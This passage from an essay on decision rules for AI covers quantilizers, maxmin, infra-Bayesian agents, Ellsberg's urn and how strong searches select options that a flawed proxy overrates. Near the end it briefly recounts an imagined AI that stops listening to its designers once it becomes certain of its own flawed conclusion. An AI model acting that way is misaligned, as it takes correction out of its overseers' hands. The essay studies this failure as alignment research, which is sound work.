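Having a set of distributions doesn't automatically solve this problem. Suppose a maxmin agent distrusts its records and allows the noise on any score recorded as precise to be anywhere from 2 to 20. In the worst case, the bad action's score of 96 is worth 19.2 and the good action's score of 12 is worth 2.4. The agent picks the bad action because its set doesn't include the true noise, 100.

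Adding the truth to the set doesn't help the agent choose between the two actions either. If the noise can be as high as 100, the actions are worth about 0.95 and 0.12 in the worst case, and the agent still picks the bad one, because discounting every suspect score by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. The agent benefits only if it also has a safe option it knows is worth at least 1, since it would then reject both actions.

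A quantilizer is harder to exploit because it assumes only a limit on the average harm under the base distribution and doesn't estimate which options have large errors. In the earlier example, a designer set this limit at 0.00005, chose *q* = 0.01 and got a guarantee of 0.99. If the true average harm is ten times higher, the guarantee falls to 0.945. This loss doesn't grow with the number of options, whereas the corrected search went from nearly perfect to disastrous as the number of bad actions rose from 5 to 1,000.

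The protection therefore comes from limiting how much the choice can depend on the scores. Taking a minimum is one way to justify such a limit, but an expected-utility maximizer could also justify one. A designer who expects undetected mistakes in the correction can compare the average results of whole search procedures, and may find that a limited search does better than an unlimited one.

### Agents that cannot describe their world

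The corrected agent would choose well if its prior gave enough probability to the truth, including the truth about its own mistakes. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't meet this condition. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

An agent's hypotheses have to be simple enough for it to work with, but the world includes the agent and perhaps others that are as complicated. As Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), the agent "is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Learning theorists call a problem *non-realizable* when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. The usual proofs that a Bayesian's predictions improve with experience don't apply to such problems.

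Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) shows how badly a Bayesian agent can predict when its assumptions are wrong. The agent assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. In fact, the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3, just before 32 tails in a row. It makes the same kind of mistake at the end of every run, so more data doesn't correct it.

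In another of Gelb's examples, a powerful predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob, who thinks that yes and no are equally likely for each. Bob can refuse to answer, or answer and win $1.10 if he is right and lose $1 if he is wrong. Bob has a single probability distribution and assumes that his answer can't affect which question Omega asks, so he always expects to profit. But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's. Bob would get both questions right only one time in four, so three times in four Omega can choose a question he will get wrong, and he loses 47.5 cents on average.

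Omega has the power that Perry attributes to nature. Soares would tell Bob to add a hypothesis that he is being predicted. Bob could also earn 5 cents on average by answering with a coin flip that Omega can't foresee. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, doesn't need an accurate model of Omega. She keeps every distribution that fits what she knows, including those in which Omega picks a question she will get wrong, so she refuses to bet.

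Infra-Bayesian agents don't fear everything, however. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions that describes part of the world and leaves the rest open. One might be that every second coin flip lands heads, with no claim about the others. The agent gives each hypothesis *Cᵢ* a weight *wᵢ*, as a Bayesian would, and takes the minimum only within each one:

$$\text{choose } f \text{ to maximize } \sum_i w_i \min_{p \in C_i} EU_p(f)$$

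An agent that learned this hypothesis about the coin would bet on every second flip and skip the rest. The agent is an ordinary Bayesian if each set contains one distribution, and it follows the maxmin rule if there is only one set.

The theory also changes how an agent learns from evidence. Consider a maxmin bettor at Ellsberg's three-colour urn who chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If the bettor only updates every distribution in *C*, red now has a worst-case chance of 1/3 and black has 0, so they want to switch from black to red. An infra-Bayesian still counts what each bet would have won on yellow. They stick with black because it is worth P(black) + P(yellow), which is 2/3 for every urn, while switching to red is worth 1/3 in the worst case.

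### What over-caution costs

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds a small agent of this kind and tests it on a repeated choice between two options, or "arms". The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the second does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first arm also has a trap that occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent leaves that probability unspecified. Regret again compares an agent with one that knows everything about its world.

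| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to a regret of 39.6. The two arms differ by 0.4 per choice there, so it chose the worse arm about 99 times.

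The Bayesian could have avoided disaster without an accurate prior. Judging by the regrets, choosing the trapped arm loses an average of 9.6 in a risky world, while avoiding it loses 0.4 in a safe one. If we ignore what it might learn along the way, a Bayesian that knew which arm gave higher rewards would avoid the trapped arm if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4 per cent. The Bayesian in the third row failed because it was almost certain of something false. The experiment therefore supports the worst-case rule only for designers who think they might make their agents that overconfident, and who can't fix this by giving dangerous possibilities a little more weight.

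In another test, the chance of a reward could change at every step, within a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for one arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm because its worst case is better. It would do so even if the first arm's chance stayed at 0.7 and the second's at 0.4, which would lower its chance of a reward by 0.3 at every step. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice because an opponent could be making the first arm look attractive to lure the agent in. If there is no opponent, the agent gives up that reward without gaining anything. They also note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed ranges would choose the second arm too.

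### What each side has to assume

An expected-utility maximizer's correction works only if its prior is accurate enough about every option its search can reach. Soares recommends that people with limited imaginations widen their error bars and expect surprises. This can make an agent less confident in general, but it doesn't help the agent identify which high scores to distrust. A maxmin agent doesn't need probabilities within its set, but the set must contain the truth and be small enough that some useful action still looks worthwhile.

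Infra-Bayesianism relaxes the demand for a complete and true hypothesis, but it still requires a true partial one. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, make this explicit. Their learner repeatedly picks an arm, and each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of possible outcome distributions. An opponent can choose any distribution that the true hypothesis *h*\* allows. The learner doesn't know *h*\*, only a class of hypotheses that contains it. Over *T* rounds, Kosoy and Pathak compare its total expected reward with *T* times

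$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward from } x]$$

This is the most that an agent who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee itself in each round. A learner can therefore have no regret and still receive much less reward than the best arm would have given, as in the test with changing rewards.

For one class of problems, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round is about a tenth as large. They also prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for them.

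A simpler algorithm in the same work selects overrated arms by design. It starts with too narrow a hypothesis about what each arm might do, so it overrates the arms, and it picks the one with the best worst case under that hypothesis. It plays this arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside what the hypothesis allows, the algorithm widens the hypothesis to include it. Kosoy and Pathak prove that it needs few such corrections, at most on the order of the logarithm of the block's length. This is a good way to learn when a disappointing block does little harm and the next one starts afresh. An optimizer cannot learn this way if its first badly overrated plan does permanent damage, because it cannot start afresh afterward.

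Their learner is also given the exact function that determines reward from the arm and the outcome. It is therefore uncertain about what will happen, but not about how good the results will be, which is the uncertainty a proxy introduces. If the reward function is the flawed proxy, the guarantee applies to the proxy score, not to true value. To protect true value, the designer would have to make it part of the unknown outcome and supply a true hypothesis connecting it to something the agent can observe.

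## Whether the argument separates AI from humans

The argument concludes that a strong optimizer has good reason to choose by the worst case and a person at Ellsberg's urn does not. This depends partly on whether people are wrong to avoid ambiguity, which economists and philosophers still dispute. If ambiguity aversion is permissible for anyone, the person at the urn makes no mistake, and the conclusion draws too sharp a contrast. If it is irrational for everyone, the optimizer shouldn't have it either. The argument's intermediate position is that this kind of caution is justified only where something selects against the chooser. By its fourth premise, a person at an ordinary urn faces no such selection, so on this position the person's caution is not justified.

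### What avoiding ambiguity can cost

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued against ambiguity aversion in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009). They claimed that people would be embarrassed by their choices at Ellsberg's urn if they saw how the same preferences made them behave when decisions come in stages. Replies included Siniscalchi's *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) and Mukerji's *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling* (2009).

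One objection to ambiguity aversion is that it makes people refuse free information. Suppose a maxmin bettor must choose between 100 dollars on "red or yellow" and 100 dollars on "black or yellow", and somebody offers to tell her first whether the ball is yellow. If she declines, she bets on "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning. If she accepts and the ball is yellow, she wins with either bet. If it isn't yellow, she bets on red, like the maxmin bettor in the discussion of infra-Bayesianism. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which has a worst-case chance of only 1/3. So she declines, and if she cares only about expected winnings in the worst case, she would pay up to 33 dollars not to be told.

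She could avoid this by sticking to her plan and betting on black whatever she hears. But then her choices depend on sunk costs, meaning costs she can't recover. Suppose the prize is 10 dollars, but yellow wins only if she has paid a fee in advance. If the ball isn't yellow, she learns this and then bets on red or black.

- With a fee of 3 dollars, her best plan is to pay and then bet on black, with expected winnings of 3.67 dollars after the fee. If she doesn't pay, the best she can guarantee is 3.33, by betting on red.
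- With a fee of 4 dollars, paying would leave her only 2.67, so she doesn't pay, and bets on red.

By the time she picks a colour, the fee no longer matters and yellow is impossible, so she has the same two bets in both cases. Yet she bets on black if she paid and on red if she didn't. An infra-Bayesian agent would do the same, because it keeps counting what each bet would have won if yellow had come up. The rule some researchers propose for AI therefore avoids the first objection but not the second.

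*On rereading Savage* (2021) makes a simpler objection, describing a set-up where ambiguity aversion is clearly irrational. One draw settles both of Ellsberg's choices, so the known pair of bets and the unknown pair each win exactly once. Someone who pays an extra dollar for the known chances in each choice is therefore certain to end up two dollars poorer than if they had taken the unknown pair.

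Al-Najjar and Weinstein, like Morris, think people make the usual choices because they misapply a heuristic that is useful in ordinary life. Soares similarly considers ambiguity aversion a bias in humans, though one that can sometimes be a useful heuristic. On this view, the habit is right when something really does select against the chooser, and according to the argument, optimizers are in that situation.

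### Information and commitment

Siniscalchi replies that the offer of information both tells the bettor something and means that she will choose a colour by her later preferences instead of her present ones. If she could bind herself now to bet on black, hearing about yellow would do her no harm. In a variation where the information is useful, she would be glad to have it. He compares her to a smoker who flushes away their cigarettes, because she wants to avoid a later choice that she now thinks is bad.

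Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison with smokers. They argued that a craving has a physical cause that thinking won't remove, whereas the bettor made up her decision rule to help her think and can change it. Siniscalchi agrees that she can, and says she should if she dislikes the choices it leads to. But if she has thought it over and still has the same preferences, he says, calling them embarrassing only expresses the critics' own taste. He does object to a bettor failing to foresee her own change of mind, because she can end up with something worse in every case.

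Siniscalchi gives a similar answer about sunk costs. No theory can allow every attitude to ambiguity, have people always carry out their plans, and also have them ignore everything that can no longer happen. Theories that keep people to their plans do so by letting what can no longer happen affect their choices. He isn't entirely comfortable with this, because under such a theory a person could receive the same information in two problems and perceive different amounts of ambiguity.

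Mukerji points out that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's key arguments don't apply to quite a few newer models of ambiguity. That is less helpful here, because the argument about AI relies on maxmin, one of the older models.

The reply about commitment may be stronger for AI than for people, because a developer can often fix a program's policy before the program learns anything, while a person has few ways to bind herself. But Kuzmics's result about Wald's approach implies that someone who can both commit and randomize always chooses as if they were maximizing expected utility. The defence therefore works best for agents whose behaviour needn't differ from that of an expected utility maximizer.

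### When no probability has good support

Others defend caution without mentioning opponents. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has never heard these words, and doesn't know whether they refer to enzymes or to grammar, has to give a probability that all cydophines are abordites. Savage's axioms permit any answer, such as 72.3 per cent. Gilboa and colleagues think it is irrational to pick a number arbitrarily and insist it is the probability.

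Choosing 50 per cent doesn't solve the problem, because each way of dividing up the possibilities gives a different "neutral" answer. If there are also semi-cydophines, we could give them a 50 per cent probability of being abordites too, or give a quarter to each of the four ways the two classes could be related.

Their more serious example is a health official who has to decide whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that prevents some deaths but may cause others. Nobody knows the exact risks, and some babies will probably die whatever the official decides. Gilboa and colleagues argue that it wouldn't be rational to make up a probability and act on it. One common alternative is to follow a default, such as standard medical practice, unless there is good reason to depart from it. Another is to use a rule with caution built in, such as maxmin, which judges each option by its worst case. Neither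 is perfectly rational, and following a rule like maxmin means giving up the sure-thing principle. But they think acting on an unsupported probability isn't perfectly rational either, so sometimes there is no perfectly rational choice.

A quantilizer combines both of these. Its base distribution is the default, and a worst-case calculation limits how far it departs from that default.

The worst-case rule also needs probability estimates. Gilboa and colleagues consider a government deciding whether to go to war over another country's suspected nuclear weapons, and object to acting on a probability of 90 per cent when the experts disagree. Using a range from 20 to 90 per cent assumes less than using a single figure, but the ends of the range also affect the decision, and the government may have no better evidence for them than for the single figure.

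If Gilboa and colleagues are right, the official has good reason to be cautious even though nobody chose the risks and no search picked them out. The argument's conclusion would be wrong about people in general, though it might still be right about people betting on Ellsberg's urn. Gilboa and colleagues find Savage's axioms more compelling when the possible states are given naturally than when an analyst has to construct them. The colours in the three-colour urn come with the problem, but a designer would have to invent a list of every way a proxy might be wrong.

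In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (2016), the philosopher Richard Bradley offers another defense of the usual choices. He argues that people can care about chances themselves, and need not value equal increases in chance equally. Suppose someone values a chance *p* of winning at √*p*, so that going from no chance to an even chance matters more to them than going from an even chance to certainty. An urn known to give an even chance is then worth √0.5, or about 0.71. An unknown urn that is equally likely to contain only winning balls or none is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. This person prefers the known urn and is still maximizing expected utility, because their utility depends on chances as well as prizes. If that taste is reasonable, anyone may have it, but it gives an AI system no reason for caution unless the people it works for share it.

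Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories hadn't shown the choices at Ellsberg's urn to be rational. He proposes that a rational person facing ambiguity aims for robustness rather than avoiding ambiguity for its own sake. The two aims usually lead to similar choices, because known odds can't turn out to be worse than expected. They lead to different choices when the unknown odds can't be worse than the known ones.

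### Two balls from the same urn

The economists Brian Jabarian and Simon Lazarus ran an experiment on such a case in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*. Participants could win 3 dollars if two balls drawn with replacement from the same urn matched in colour. The chance of winning is one-half if the urn holds equal numbers of two colours, and higher for any other mix.

The 708 participants stated how much each bet was worth to them by comparing it with sure payments from 0 to 3 dollars, rather than choosing between the bets directly. Some of these answers determined what they earned.

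| Bet | Chance of winning | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|
| One ball from the known urn, matching a colour the participant picks | 1/2 | $1.18 |
| Two balls from the known urn, matching each other | 1/2 | $1.10 |
| Two balls from the unknown urn, matching each other | at least 1/2 | $1.01 |

The 2022 draft of *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* gives 55 per cent as the share who avoided the unknown urn, while the 2023 version mentions both 55 and 45 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they compare different bets. Of the participants, 54.9 per cent valued the one-ball bet more than the bet on the unknown urn, and 44.6 per cent valued the two-ball bet on the known urn more than the bet on the unknown urn. The lower figure is the better measure of ambiguity aversion because its two bets differ only in the urn. About half of the 17-cent gap between the top and bottom rows of the table is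 between the two bets with known chances, so something other than ambiguity must cause that half. Some of the 44.6 per cent may reflect careless answers, but the average difference of about 9 cents between the two urns is more than seven times its standard error.

Suspicion about the urn's original contents can't explain this, but participants could have suspected that somebody would change the contents between draws. Jabarian and Lazarus tested for this by offering one ball from each urn, in either order. Someone who expected tampering should prefer to draw from the unknown urn first, because nobody could then change it in response to the other ball. Participants valued the two orders about equally. They also valued two draws from one unknown urn about as much as one draw from each of two unknown urns.

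Misunderstanding is harder to rule out. A group of 179 participants also valued two-ball bets on urns they knew a little more about. On average, they valued the bet at 99 cents when the urn had 40 to 60 red balls in 100, 132 cents when it had 60 to 100, and 208 cents when it had 95 to 100. Most of them therefore understood that a lopsided urn is better. Seeing these bets did not reduce the group's avoidance of the fully unknown urn, but only half of them saw the bets beforehand, which would have diluted any effect.

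But the same group valued the fully unknown urn at 97 cents, no more than the one with 40 to 60 red balls. If every mix is equally likely, the chance of winning is about 67 per cent with the fully unknown urn and 51 per cent with the other. Perhaps people's dislike of the wider range cancelled out the better odds. Or perhaps many knew that an urn of mostly red balls is good but didn't work out that an unknown urn can't be bad.

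Complexity may be part of the explanation. Jabarian and Lazarus found that ambiguity aversion correlated strongly with aversion to complicated bets with known odds. In *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, De Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025) found that people undervalue options they find complex, in tasks as different as updating beliefs and judging what they see. The effect was larger in people who were more ambiguity averse and who found the tasks more complex. De Clippel and colleagues suggest that complexity creates a kind of ambiguity in people's own minds, and that many people respond to it with caution.

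Suspicion affected some bets in the experiments with hostile urn fillers, but it gave people no reason to avoid the unknown urn here, where its chance of winning was never smaller than the known urn's. Many avoided it anyway, which fits Al-Najjar and Weinstein's idea of a misapplied habit. Maxmin can't explain this choice because it never ranks the known urn above the unknown one in this case. Bradley's account can't explain it either, because anyone who prefers larger chances of winning would take the unknown urn. The participants who avoided that urn were therefore not using the rule that the argument recommends for AI, and their behaviour is no evidence for or against it.

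### People who search hard

The fourth premise is true of a bettor choosing between two colours, but it doesn't extend to everything people do. A research funder may receive thousands of proposals, score them all, and support the one that looks best. Suppose one proposal in 500 contains a mistake that makes it worthless but also raises its score above that of every sound proposal. The chance that one of these wins is the chance that at least one of them is in the pool:

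| Chooser | Options compared | Chance that a worthless one wins |
|---|---|---|
| Program that keeps the best of 4 drafts | 4 | 0.8% |
| Editor choosing among 100 submissions | 100 | 18% |
| Funder choosing among 5,000 proposals | 5,000 | over 99.9% |

With the same rate of mistakes, the human institution is in far more danger than the program. The remedy is also the same. If the funder drew lots among the 500 best-scoring proposals, it would have about a 2 per cent chance of picking one of the ten or so worthless ones. It would then be using a quantilizer, with all the submitted proposals as the base distribution and *q* set to 0.1.

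So the line doesn't fall between AI and people. It doesn't depend on the strength of the search alone, either. If the scores contained only normal errors of the same size for every proposal, the best-looking of 5,000 would still be the best one to pick, and comparing more of them would help. What matters is how many options the search compares relative to how rare the harmful errors are. If a fraction ε of the options have such errors, a search over *n* options finds at least one with probability

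$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which is close to *n*ε while that product is small. The danger becomes serious when *n* approaches 1/ε.

A strong search also makes the outcome depend on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a developer checks 3,000 options at random and finds no harmful errors. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this rules out error rates above about 1 in 1,000, but not lower ones. The next table shows how likely a search is to find a harmful error, first if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and then according to two Bayesians who updated on the same clean checks, one starting from a uniform prior over the error rate and the other from the Jeffreys prior. Both priors are standard choices for someone who knows nothing about the rate.

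| Options searched | Highest rate not ruled out | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 25% | 13% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 97% | 83% |

For a choice between two options, all three figures are negligible, so it doesn't matter which prior the developer uses. In a search over 1,000, the danger is nearly twice as likely under one conventional prior as under the other, and the evidence doesn't show which is right. Gilboa and colleagues describe this situation, in which an important decision depends on a probability that nobody can justify. A strong search can create this situation even if the proxy looked flawless in testing. Over 100,000 options, a Bayesian with either prior would expect trouble, so the worst-case rule adds less.

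Selection therefore supports caution even if the errors don't behave like an opponent, because it moves the choice into a region where evidence is lacking. A person betting on Ellsberg's urn also lacks evidence about the mix of black and yellow balls, but comparing more bets doesn't increase their ignorance.

AI differs from people here mostly in degree. A program can compare a million options more easily than a committee can read a hundred proposals. To keep the chance of a harmful error below 1 per cent over a million options, ε would have to be below about 1 in 100 million, which is too low for ordinary testing to confirm. But counting only the options that a system compares when it is used can be misleading. A language model that writes one answer does no search at that point, but its developers may have trained it for thousands of steps against a flawed reward, and that training would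 already have selected for whatever the reward overrates.

### Whose rule it is

An agent and its designer can follow different principles, since the agent chooses an action and the designer chooses the rule for selecting it. The designer can therefore reason about the worst case even if the agent does not. A quantilizer never calculates a minimum, because its designer accounts for the worst case when choosing *q*.

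Conversely, a designer who maximizes expected utility might build an agent that follows a worst-case rule. In the experiment with a trapped arm, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 when most worlds were risky and 39.6 when few were. The medians for the Bayesian agent that expected few risky worlds were 609.6 and 0.4. If we treat these medians as averages, a designer who could build only these two agents should choose the infra-Bayesian one if they think there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that most worlds are risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to estimate that chance itself. But this supports building a worst-case agent only where the designer can't trust the agent's prior.

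Designers also have a reason for caution that a single bettor lacks. *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (2025) points out that a bet that simply wins or loses is no riskier when its odds are unknown, though people often think it is. The variance of the outcome depends only on the expected chance of winning. If that is one half, the variance is the same whether the chance is known to be one half or could be anything.

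This changes when the same unknown chance applies many times. Someone who makes 100 separate bets at a known even chance will win 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If all 100 bets depend on one unknown chance, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation is about 29. A designer who puts one proxy into many copies of a system is in the second position, because a flaw in the proxy affects every copy. So is a bank that uses one flawed credit score for every applicant. Ordinary risk aversion then gives both a reason to dislike unknown odds, even without the worst-case rule.

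Refusing information also looks less foolish from the designer's standpoint. Yudkowsky's imagined AI stopped listening to people once it had scanned a brain and become certain of what its flawed procedure would output. From the AI's point of view, it had learned something and acted on it. Its designers would have preferred it to keep listening whatever it found, just as Siniscalchi's bettor would like to bind herself to bet on black. The designers have a better reason than she does, because they suspect that the AI will draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence, while she only expects to want something different.

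An agent that suspected its own scores could in principle reason this way, but it would be using judgments that may contain the same errors. The designer can compare the agent with something outside it, such as records of how trusted people behaved. That advantage shrinks if the designer also chose among thousands of candidate systems by their scores on a test. A funder acts as a designer too when it commits to a lottery among the top tenth before any proposals arrive. It does so for the same reason, since its staff may be convinced after reading the proposals that this year's highest score is the exception.
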